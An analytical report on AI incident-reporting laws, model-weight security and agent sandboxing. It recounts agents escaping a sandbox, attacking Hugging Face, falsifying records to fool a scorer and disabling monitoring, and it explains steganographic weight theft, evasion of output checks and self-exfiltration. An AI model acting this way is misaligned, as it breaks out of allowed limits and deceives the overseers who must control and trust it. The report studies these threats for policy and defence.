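California can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to report. New York and Illinois can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million every 26 minutes, so the fine alone is unlikely to change its behaviour. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the penalties apply only to large ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

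The penalties also apply when a large developer doesn't follow its own published safety framework, which must explain how the developer secures unreleased weights. A theft that isn't reportable could still lead to a penalty if investigators found that the company hadn't followed its framework.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of these developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), but the audits don't start until 2028.

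### Does the Hugging Face breach qualify?

Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The breach caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so it could be reportable only as deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena, of the legal research institute LawAI, analyzed that category in July and found every element uncertain. The reports that OpenAI and the independent investigators published in August change that assessment somewhat.

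They first question whether the agents were deceptive. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, but they may simply have used every available means of solving the task. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Investigators later found that some agents had tried to falsify their records.

That strengthens the case for deception, but the agents said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and it is debatable whether the scorer was part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". The agents believed that it checked how they had obtained their answers, which would make it a kind of monitor, but it didn't check this. The law refers to deceptive techniques used "to subvert" controls, which arguably describes a purpose and doesn't require success. The escape from the sandbox plainly subverted OpenAI's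 controls, but the agents escaped by exploiting a software flaw, which isn't deception in the ordinary sense.

Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets the requirement about evaluations. OpenAI was running an evaluation, but it was designed to elicit hacking within a controlled environment, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. This seems right, because a company could otherwise avoid reporting almost anything that happened during a test.

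They consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy, because the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and most improvements in a model's capabilities increase risk to some extent. This part of their reading is the easiest to contest, because the legal test is what the incident demonstrates about future risk, and an incident can demonstrate a large risk while doing little damage. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both.

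A billion dollars in damage is also more likely than it sounds. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and caused damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. The Hugging Face breach could have spread to other companies similarly. So deception, rather than catastrophic risk, is probably the weakest part of the case for reporting.

If the breach qualified and the 15 days began on 20 July, when OpenAI traced it to its agents, California's deadline was 4 August. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one as a precaution.

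A later discovery may fit the category better. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That is much closer to subverting a developer's monitoring than fooling a test scorer is. Whether it fits would still depend on whether the agents used deception to do it and how much risk this demonstrated.

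### What attorneys general have done

In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the breach. At the start of October he served OpenAI with a subpoena asking further questions about cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco.

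The suit relies on older and more general law than SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that it is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Neither claim requires the breach to be a critical safety incident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. He also says the company misled the public about its safeguards.

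No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the breach.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and to give up any profits from them. He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Bonta has referred to 80 known incidents, which would bring $200,000 in penalties if each were one violation. If each customer who saw a misleading statement counted as a violation, a million customers would bring the total to $2.5 billion.

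Bonta also complained that OpenAI had not given detailed information about dozens of other incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). An attorney general can subpoena such details, but only after learning that there is something to ask about.

Other states have also put pressure on OpenAI, including Pennsylvania, which joined a coalition demanding transparency from the company. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office describes the model involved as one that OpenAI had "released" in July, but OpenAI says it never intended to release the research model that did most of the work.

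In September, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI developers. Each of the three state laws already lets developers comply with its reporting rules by meeting a federal standard that the state has accepted as at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits. Until there is such a standard, a developer covered by all three laws has to report to each state separately.

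### Rules for any company that is hacked

Ordinary cybersecurity law treats Hugging Face, as the victim of a cyberattack, much as it would if the attacker had been a person. The EU's NIS2 Directive applies, through national laws, mostly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, banking, health and cloud computing. They must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

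An incident can be significant under NIS2 even if it has not yet caused harm, as long as it could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. For cloud companies and some other digital businesses, the Commission's detailed rules also list incidents that cause, or could cause, the loss of trade secrets. Model weights are very probably trade secrets. A company covered by these rules could therefore have to send a warning within a day if its weights were stolen, though the same theft would not be reportable under the weights category in California. It is less certain that a company that only develops models and sells access to them counts as a cloud provider.

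Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents affecting a product's security, with a first warning due within 24 hours. If AI agents escaped a sandbox today through an unknown flaw in a commercial product, the product's maker might have to report the flaw. However, the Act defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used, and it is unclear whether an agent that nobody told to attack counts as malicious, or even as an actor.

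Under the GDPR, a company must tell its data protection authority about a breach of personal data within 72 hours, whatever the attacker's motives, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only where the risk is high. The WorkOS breach is the kind of case this duty is meant to cover, if any of the affected customers were in the EU.

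The GDPR could apply to stolen weights too. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national authorities, said a model trained on personal data can't automatically be considered anonymous. If someone could extract personal data from a model's weights, stealing the weights might be a personal data breach.

In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them, so a theft of valuable model weights could qualify. An attack by a company's AI agents on somebody else's servers is less clearly covered, unless it also compromised the company's own systems.

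A broader federal reporting requirement has been delayed. CIRCIA, a 2022 law, directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to require critical-infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for completing it, and then aimed for May 2026. Companies don't have to report under the law until a final rule takes effect.

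China has some of the shortest deadlines. Since November 2025, most network operators there have had four hours to report a serious incident to the cyberspace authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. A leak of more than a million people's personal information counts as serious. China's 2023 rules on public generative AI services also require providers to report users they find using their services for illegal activities. A provider would have to report a customer who directed a hacking campaign, but not an AI agent that chose a target itself during an internal test.

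The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | What triggers a report | First deadline | Recipient | Must AI involvement be stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Yes, to explain why the incident qualifies |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, for the same reason |
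| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Yes, for the same reason |
| NIS2, EU | Significant incident at a covered organisation | 24 hours | National authority or incident response team | Not expressly |
| Cyber Resilience Act, EU | Actively exploited flaw, or severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours | National incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Not expressly |
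| GDPR, EU | Personal data breach, unless risk is unlikely | 72 hours | Data protection authority | Not expressly |
| Securities rules, US | Material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days from finding it material | Securities and Exchange Commission, in a public filing | Not expressly |
| CIRCIA, US (needs a final rule) | Substantial incident at a critical-infrastructure company | 72 hours from reasonable belief | CISA | Not expressly, as proposed |
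| Incident rules, China | Serious network incident | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Cyberspace authorities; for critical infrastructure, its sector regulator and the police | Not expressly |

A victim that knows an AI agent attacked it would often mention this anyway when describing the cause. But most victims don't know, and the general rules don't require the agent's developer, which might know, to report the attack. The rules would apply to OpenAI mainly when it is the victim, as when its agents took control of part of its own research infrastructure on 19 July.

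### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena object that the state laws require a developer to report only after it has established that its model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has increased, even though regulators need reports to find such things out. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even if they cause no harm. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, or that show a failure of safety or security measures.

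The case for including theft is very strong, because a provider can't recover stolen weights and may never see the harm that results. "Unexpected" is a worse trigger because it depends on what the developer expected, so a company that had come to regard sandbox escapes as routine would have less to report. Directly observable triggers would work better, such as unauthorised access to weights or an agent's unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. The original RAISE Act came close to using such triggers, but it required evidence of increased risk, which left developers with much the same problem that Arnold and Llerena describe.

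New York may be able to expand its reporting requirements without a new law. Its office can adopt rules to implement RAISE and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The law's examples include further information after a critical safety incident, but whether this power covers events that don't meet that definition is debatable. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have this kind of flexibility because an event that is surprising now may be well understood in a year.

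They also want more reporting on models that the public can't use. The state laws already require some, since large developers have to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. How useful these summaries are depends on the quality of the assessments. METR has pointed out that with regular reports, developers don't have to rush their assessments before a release.

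The usual objection to broader reporting, its cost, is weak for reports this short. Much of the expense comes from finding incidents and deciding whether the law covers them. A simple trigger could even save money, because an engineer can tell whether an agent got into another company's server without weeks of legal argument over whether it "deceived" its developer. Arnold and Llerena suggest a light reporting duty for a wide range of events and more demanding reports for a narrower range.

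The worry that reports would overwhelm regulators is more serious. In September, developers and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. If a regulator received 20,000 reports and spent an hour on each, the work would take about 12 people a year. But the number of reports depends mostly on the reporting threshold. Anthropic's audit of its cybersecurity tests found only six break-ins, which any regulator could handle. Companies could send figures for minor events in periodic summaries, which Arnold and Llerena would allow them to aggregate and anonymise.

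The most difficult objection is that a duty to report gives companies a reason not to look for problems. Arnold and Llerena point out that if the duty covers only what a risk assessment finds, it rewards a company for doing a poor assessment or none, so they would set minimum requirements for assessments. In California's suit, Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosure about disabled monitoring as evidence against the company, and a rival might conclude that it is safer not to know about such problems. That would be risky, since the suit also accuses OpenAI of inadequate monitoring.

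Aviation deals with this partly by separating reporting from punishment. In the United States, pilots and others can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. In Illinois, by contrast, developers must report to the attorney general, the only official who can sue them for penalties under the law, and the law doesn't promise leniency for prompt reporting. A reduced penalty for prompt reporting would give developers some reason to look for incidents, though full immunity would go too far for a company whose carelessness harmed others.

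Reports are also of little use unless they reach someone who can act on them. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states restrict the sharing of what they learn about internal use. The criticism is fair for California and Illinois, whose laws expressly allow officials to share incident reports with the federal government but not the summaries on internal use. New York allows both. The public will see only anonymised annual reports, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

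## How are model weights kept from leaving?

Providers can encrypt model weights, restrict who and what can reach them, and limit how much data leaves the machines that hold them. Together these measures can make theft slow and risky, but they can't rule it out while a model serves customers. The model's answers have to leave the server, and an attacker who controls the server can hide stolen data in them.

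### The attackers a provider has to plan for

Under the Code, each signatory sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers its security measures should withstand. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the goal must include "non-state external threats". These are operations comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, and who start with major attack infrastructure but no access to the target. A well-organised criminal group could afford this. Ten people on €100,000 a year would cost €500,000 for six months, half the budget.

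The goal must also cover insiders, including senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and the model itself. The Code doesn't mention states, but signatories must include any "other expected threat actors", and the provider of one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that states aren't among them.

A common way to describe such goals is a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research organisation. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise the levels by the attackers each can probably stop:

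- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professionals who make a moderate effort or pick targets opportunistically;
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders;
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence agencies;
- SL5: most of those institutions' top-priority operations.

The Code doesn't require a particular security level, but its minimum is closest to SL3. A signatory's Model Report must explain how far its measures align with guidance such as the RAND report. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote that report, counts 38 distinct attack routes in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, so reaching any level takes many measures at once.

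SL5 assumes a much stronger attacker than SL3. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. That is a hundred times as many people as in the Code's definition and roughly a thousand times the money.

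### Guarding the files

Appendix 4 of the Code lists security objectives and gives at least one measure for each. A signatory can use a different measure if it achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its Model Report. A signatory can also phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable.

Some measures are ordinary office security, such as multi-factor authentication, phishing filters, rules about USB drives and timely software updates. These matter because an outsider with no access may well start with an employee's email account rather than the server that holds the weights.

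The measures specific to weights cover "unreleased" parameters. This presumably means weights that the provider has not published, including those of a model that customers already use through the provider's servers.

The Code asks providers to keep a registry of every device and location that stores the weights, because they can't protect copies they have forgotten about. It also asks for alerts when someone copies the weights to a device the company doesn't manage. These measures aren't trivial. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this will probably become rarer.

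Encryption scrambles the files so that a thief who takes a hard drive or taps a cable can't read them without the key. The Code mentions encryption with at least 256-bit security. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all, so an attacker would do better to steal the key. The Code therefore calls for storing keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to prevent their extraction.

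A server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The Code allows decryption only for legitimate use and only into temporary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. This leaves no readable copy on a disk, but it doesn't protect the weights from an attacker who controls the server while the model is running.

Confidential computing is meant to stop that attacker. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that neither administrators nor the rest of the machine can read. In theory, even an intruder who has taken over the operating system can't read the weights there. Before the provider sends the decryption key, the hardware has to prove cryptographically what it is and which software it is running, a step called attestation.

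The Code calls for confidential computing only "as appropriate", and current chips have security gaps. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips depend partly on a protected area in the server's main processor, so they can't fully isolate their memory on their own. Vendors also don't claim that their commercial products withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak data that none would leak alone. Fixing these problems may require new chips, and hardware security features take years to develop.

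### People and programs with access

An attacker can bribe, threaten or impersonate anyone who can read the weights. Suppose each of these people has one chance in a thousand per year of leaking the weights or losing control of their account. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then about 63% with 1,000 people and about 5% with 50. Under the Code, signatories should authorise only the people and software that need access, and check the list at least every six months.

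Most staff who work with a model don't need to read the weight files, because they can prompt the model, measure its performance or train it further through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. The Code calls for "hardening" these interfaces. A security team or an automated tool reviews their code for weaknesses, and limits on their output make the weights harder to extract. Only a small number of people should have access that bypasses these protections.

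Approval by two people stops a lone insider, or an outsider with one stolen account, from copying the weights. Appendix 4 doesn't list it, but Thiergart and colleagues require it for critical operations on the models that need the most protection. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and their failures are independent, both will fail one time in a million. In practice, colleagues trust each other, and someone who approves every request without reading it adds no protection.

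### How egress limits work

An intruder who gets past these defences still has to move the files out. An egress limit caps the amount of data that can leave a data centre or a group of servers. Unlike most other defences, it limits a theft whatever method the intruder uses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

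The time a theft takes is the file size in bits divided by the connection speed. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. At one gigabit per second (10^9 bits), copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table gives the times for slower connections and smaller files.

| Files | Size | 1 gigabit/s | 10 megabits/s | 100 kilobits/s |
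|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights, 2 bytes each | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 5.1 years |
| 1 trillion weights, 1 byte each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 2.5 years |
| 1 trillion weights, 1.15 bits each | 144 GB | 19 minutes | 1.3 days | 133 days |
| 100 billion weights, 1 byte each | 100 GB | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 93 days |

Delay helps stop a theft only if somebody notices before the copying finishes. Copying the one-terabyte model at 10 megabits per second takes about ten days, which is also the 2024 median time for organisations to detect an intrusion, as cited by Air and colleagues. A tighter limit gives defenders a much better chance of catching the theft in time. It may also make the theft pointless, since a copy that takes two and a half years to arrive will probably be obsolete.

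The cap has to apply to the servers as a group. If 10,000 servers each have their own limit of 10 megabits per second, an attacker who controls them all can send one ten-thousandth of the terabyte from each and finish in 80 seconds. An intruder may also be able to change a limit set in software. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if every other defence fails and nobody notices.

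### What compression changes

The limit is weaker if the thief can shrink the files first. Companies already compress weights so that models run faster, but a running model has to be able to use the compressed weights efficiently. A thief only needs the files to contain enough information to repair the model afterwards with further training.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested heavy compression on small open-weight models. They sorted the weights into groups, replaced each group with the nearest entry in a short list of typical patterns, and encoded the remaining errors the same way. After decompressing the weights, they trained the models further to restore their performance.

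The best result came from Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. At 1.15 bits per weight, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, down from 56.5% before compression. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

Qwen2-7B, a larger model, did worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when it was compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model lost nearly half its advantage over guessing. But its repair training used 50 million tokens instead of a billion, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress.

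Brown and colleagues suspect the opposite. They suggest that Llama-3-70B might compress 160-fold, because its weights changed surprisingly little when compressed that much. But they didn't fully test what the compressed model could still do, and small changes to the weights can matter a lot, so the 160-fold figure is a hypothesis. The 14-fold figure is reasonable evidence that thieves could compress weights further than ordinary methods do.

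Defenders can try to make weights harder to compress or to reassemble, but neither approach has worked well so far. Brown and colleagues retrained a model so that its weights followed fewer patterns, but this made them only 3% to 10% harder to compress. They also considered regularly changing the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together, but an attacker could largely undo these changes with standard mathematics.

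A hidden watermark looked more promising. The researchers wrote a 128-bit message into one layer of a model, enough to record when and where a copy was made, and could still read it after further training. Adding it took a tenth of a second. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, but a provider could use it to identify which data centre a stolen copy came from. The researchers didn't test whether a thief who knew about the watermark could remove it.

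### Why egress can't be zero

A provider could stop network theft entirely by disconnecting the servers, but then customers would get no answers. Even text-only answers produce considerable traffic. Brown and colleagues assume a service with 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages, or 240,000 bits, for a total of three terabytes a day. A cap set at exactly that amount would still let a one-terabyte model leave in eight hours if an attacker could replace all the answers with stolen data.

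Customers would notice, of course, so the attacker has to hide the data in normal-looking answers. This is called steganography. In Brown and colleagues' scenario, the attacker has broken into the servers and also controls 200,000 customer accounts, which receive the answers. About a tenth of each answer's bits can carry hidden data. The time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

where *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the bits sent to each user per day, *N* the number of accounts and *s* the fraction that can carry hidden data. For a model of 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, the theft takes 6,000 days without compression. Compressed 32-fold, it takes about 188. If users also receive one image a day, the compressed model is gone in less than four days, because images are much larger than text.

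Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. The attacker's chance of finishing undetected over T days is then (1 − 0.001)^T, or about 0.2% over 6,000 days and 83% over 188. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. With a 1% daily chance of detection, the 83% falls to 15%. They acknowledge that in their model the risk of detection doesn't rise when the attacker does more, which favors an attacker running 200,000 fake accounts. Their tests also don't support 32-fold compression without a substantial loss of ability.

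Compressing legitimate answers also allows a tighter cap. A language model can predict most of an ordinary text, so if the sender and receiver have the same small model, the sender only needs to transmit what the model would get wrong. Rinberg and colleagues shrank chatbot answers to about a tenth of their size this way, measured against an uncompressed list of tokens. The cap could then be roughly ten times lower without cutting anyone off. The method is fragile because the two copies of the small model must make exactly the same predictions, and small numerical differences between machines can garble the rest of the text.

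They also tested a more extreme version in which the strong model sends no text. A weaker model outside the protected area drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the strong model replies with ten bits. Leaking one terabyte this way would take 800 billion replies. On eight sets of problems, the weaker model then solved between 7% and 72% of those that only stronger models had solved before. But most of this improvement also appeared when the weaker model answered its own questions, so the strong model contributed fairly little, and few customers would pay for a top model used this way.

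### Checking the answers for hidden data

A provider can also check the model's output directly for hidden data. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers. Those numbers come from a seed, a starting value that the provider can record. Given the same prompt and seed, a second, trusted server should produce almost the same answer. An attacker who hides data in the answer has to change some of its tokens, and the trusted server can detect the changes.

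Checking an answer takes less compute than producing it, because the second server can process the finished text all at once instead of one token at a time. It also needs to check only a sample of the traffic.

Even honest servers can produce different outputs from the same input, because tiny rounding differences sometimes change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen. In their 2025 paper on output checking, Rinberg and colleagues estimated how likely each token was to result from such differences, and calculated how much data an attacker could hide by using only tokens that the check would accept. For a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the hidden data would be less than 0.5% of the information in the output. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

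The false alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract puts it below 10^-2, or 1%, but its introduction puts it at 10^-2 percent, or 0.01%. For every billion tokens checked, the first rate would mean up to ten million false alarms and the second 100,000. Both are too many for a provider to shut down a service over one strange token. The paper leaves each provider to decide how to combine the evidence from many tokens.

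Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, offer a way to do this. Their method keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each response, it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q),

where *A* is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ determines how strongly the score reacts. If *q* is 0.1 and λ is 2, a suspicious response multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one by 0.8. Six suspicious responses in a row would take it past 200, where the alarm goes off. On honest traffic the score has no tendency to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The full method averages seven such scores for mismatches of different sizes. With an allowance for errors in estimating *q*,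 the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with simulated traffic of 250 responses at a time. If the attacker didn't know the seed, the method caught every attack, typically after 6 to 14 responses, with no false alarms. The 2025 check missed all these attacks and raised an alarm on all the honest traffic. The comparison is a little unfair, because they set the 2025 check to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, a rule its designers hadn't proposed.

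An attacker who knows the seed is much harder to catch, because they can change tokens only where two were nearly tied, and honest servers also disagree there. The new method caught every such attack on Qwen3-32B that leaked about 0.026 bits per token or more. On a related model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none, even at 0.030 bits per token, because answers from honest servers varied more.

Leaking a one-terabyte model at 0.03 bits per token would take about 270 trillion tokens, so slow leaks are a poor way to steal weights. They work well for small secrets such as a 256-bit encryption key, which would take about 8,500 tokens, roughly the length of a long magazine article. A thief who already has the encrypted files needs only that key. Research secrets are small too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey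 one.

Output checking detects differences between what the model produced and what the server sent, so it can also miss self-exfiltration. If an agent could read its own weight files and chose to write them into its answers, the trusted server would reproduce the same answers and the check would detect no difference. The 2025 paper explicitly excludes this case. Egress limits would still slow such a model down, and the sandboxes around agents are supposed to keep it from reaching the files.

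### What providers claim and who checks

Anthropic has made some of the most specific public claims about protecting model weights. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights and limits on outgoing bandwidth. It expected the bandwidth limits to eventually become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet low enough. Anthropic aimed its security standard at the time at non-state attackers and didn't promise to stop sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

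OpenAI's 2025 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe access control, hardened infrastructure, egress controls and monitoring in general terms. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND security levels up to SL4 for models with particular dangerous capabilities. These recommendations are for future models and do not mean that the company has reached those levels.

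These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders have published little that would confirm them. Secrecy is partly justified because a detailed description of the defences would help an attacker. But a provider could publish how its egress limit compares with the size of its largest model, or the result of an outside test, without revealing how the defences work.

The most telling public evidence about OpenAI's security is an accident on 19 July 2026, when its own agents broke into part of its research infrastructure. The incident shows that an attacker starting from a test environment could reach passwords and keys inside the company, though it doesn't show that the agents could have reached any weights.

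The Code gives providers discretion over who tests their security. Appendix 4.5 calls for independent security reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the provider judges whether it is. The appendix also calls for frequent red-teaming, in which experts test defences by trying to break in, but these experts may be the provider's own staff. Other measures include rewards for outsiders who find flaws in public-facing systems, tests of employees' integrity, and software that monitors every device for intruders, with a team to respond to its alerts.

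If an outside firm reviews the security, the signatory must include any available report in its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office would see it, but the public probably wouldn't. Expert firms can also make mistakes. Irregular, whose chief executive helped write RAND's report on protecting weights, supplied the test environments that mistakenly gave Anthropic's models internet access.

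### The price of stopping a state

Thiergart and colleagues' draft comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the task force evidently doesn't think they are yet. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but their companies don't necessarily endorse it.

The draft goes far beyond Appendix 4. It puts the most sensitive models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. Only small "weight enclaves" on that network hold the weights. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and hardware limits the data that can leave it. The buildings follow American rules for handling classified information, including shielding against stray radio signals that could reveal what a computer is doing. Staff with the highest clearance undergo deep background checks and intensive monitoring. The draft leaves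 open whether a private company can vet people well enough without a government's help.

An air gap also prevents customers from using the model over the internet. The draft accepts this because it mainly concerns companies close to automating AI research, whose best models may be worth more used internally than sold. A provider that serves a model to millions of people online can't use an air gap and has to rely on weaker protection.

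Enclaves would slow researchers' daily work because all code has to pass testing and get a cryptographic signature before it runs in one. If that took two hours, a researcher who changes a program five times a day would spend ten hours waiting. The draft reduces the waiting by moving experiments that don't need the weights out of the enclave, but training and much of the research into how models work have to stay inside.

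Training across several sites might become impossible, because the sites have to exchange updates to the weights. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, a full update is two terabytes, which would take 18.5 days to send at 10 megabits per second. The draft suggests carrying encrypted drives between buildings instead, perhaps once a day, but calls this idea speculative. Companies that have already spread their computing power across many sites would lose the most.

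Delaying is also risky, because secure buildings and chips with the right features take years. A company that waits until a state wants to steal its model can't add them in time. The task force proposes preparing the slow parts now, so that a company could switch to full SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. Until it switches, its researchers could keep working at close to their normal speed.

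## How are agents kept from attacking outside systems?

Companies isolate the machines that agents work on, restrict the agents' network access and credentials, train models to refuse harmful requests, and monitor what the agents do. All of these measures have gaps, so a company needs several at once. After the breaches of summer 2026, Anthropic admitted that its hacking tests had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) likewise concludes that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone.

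Appendix 4.4 of the Code lists sandboxes among its measures against insider threats, a category that includes the model itself. Appendix 4 mainly protects the provider's weights, so a sandbox could serve that purpose and still leave outside systems exposed. Anthropic says the machines in its tests had no access to its sensitive systems, but they were connected to the internet. The duty to protect outsiders comes from the Code's broader requirement to reduce systemic risks such as cyber offence. In the European Commission's text, that requirement covers a model's whole life, including development before it reaches the market.

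### Isolated machines and restricted networks

One strong kind of sandbox is a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer run by software. An agent that takes control of the simulated computer still has to break out of the software running it, but that software can have flaws. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack its research environment, and the agents found ways to escape from virtual machines and to send messages between tasks that should have been separate.

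A sandbox often needs outside services, for instance to install software, check identities or store logs, and agents could escape through any of these connections. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through an unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied software. OpenAI then removed many connections but kept some for measurements, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's test agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service, which gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since patched software and tightened the network restrictions.

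The safest starting point is to block all outgoing traffic and then permit particular connections. This stops an agent from using a route that somebody forgot to close, but a permitted service may still pass the agent's requests on to the internet. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and in its hacking tests the sandbox should normally connect only to the service that runs the model.

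OpenAI now trains its most advanced models in an "offline world", a stored copy of the web where agents can practise browsing and using applications. It plans to continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access" but hasn't specified those safeguards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. An offline copy protects outsiders during training and most tests, but not from released agents that need the real internet for tasks such as booking flights or managing a website.

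### Credentials with few rights

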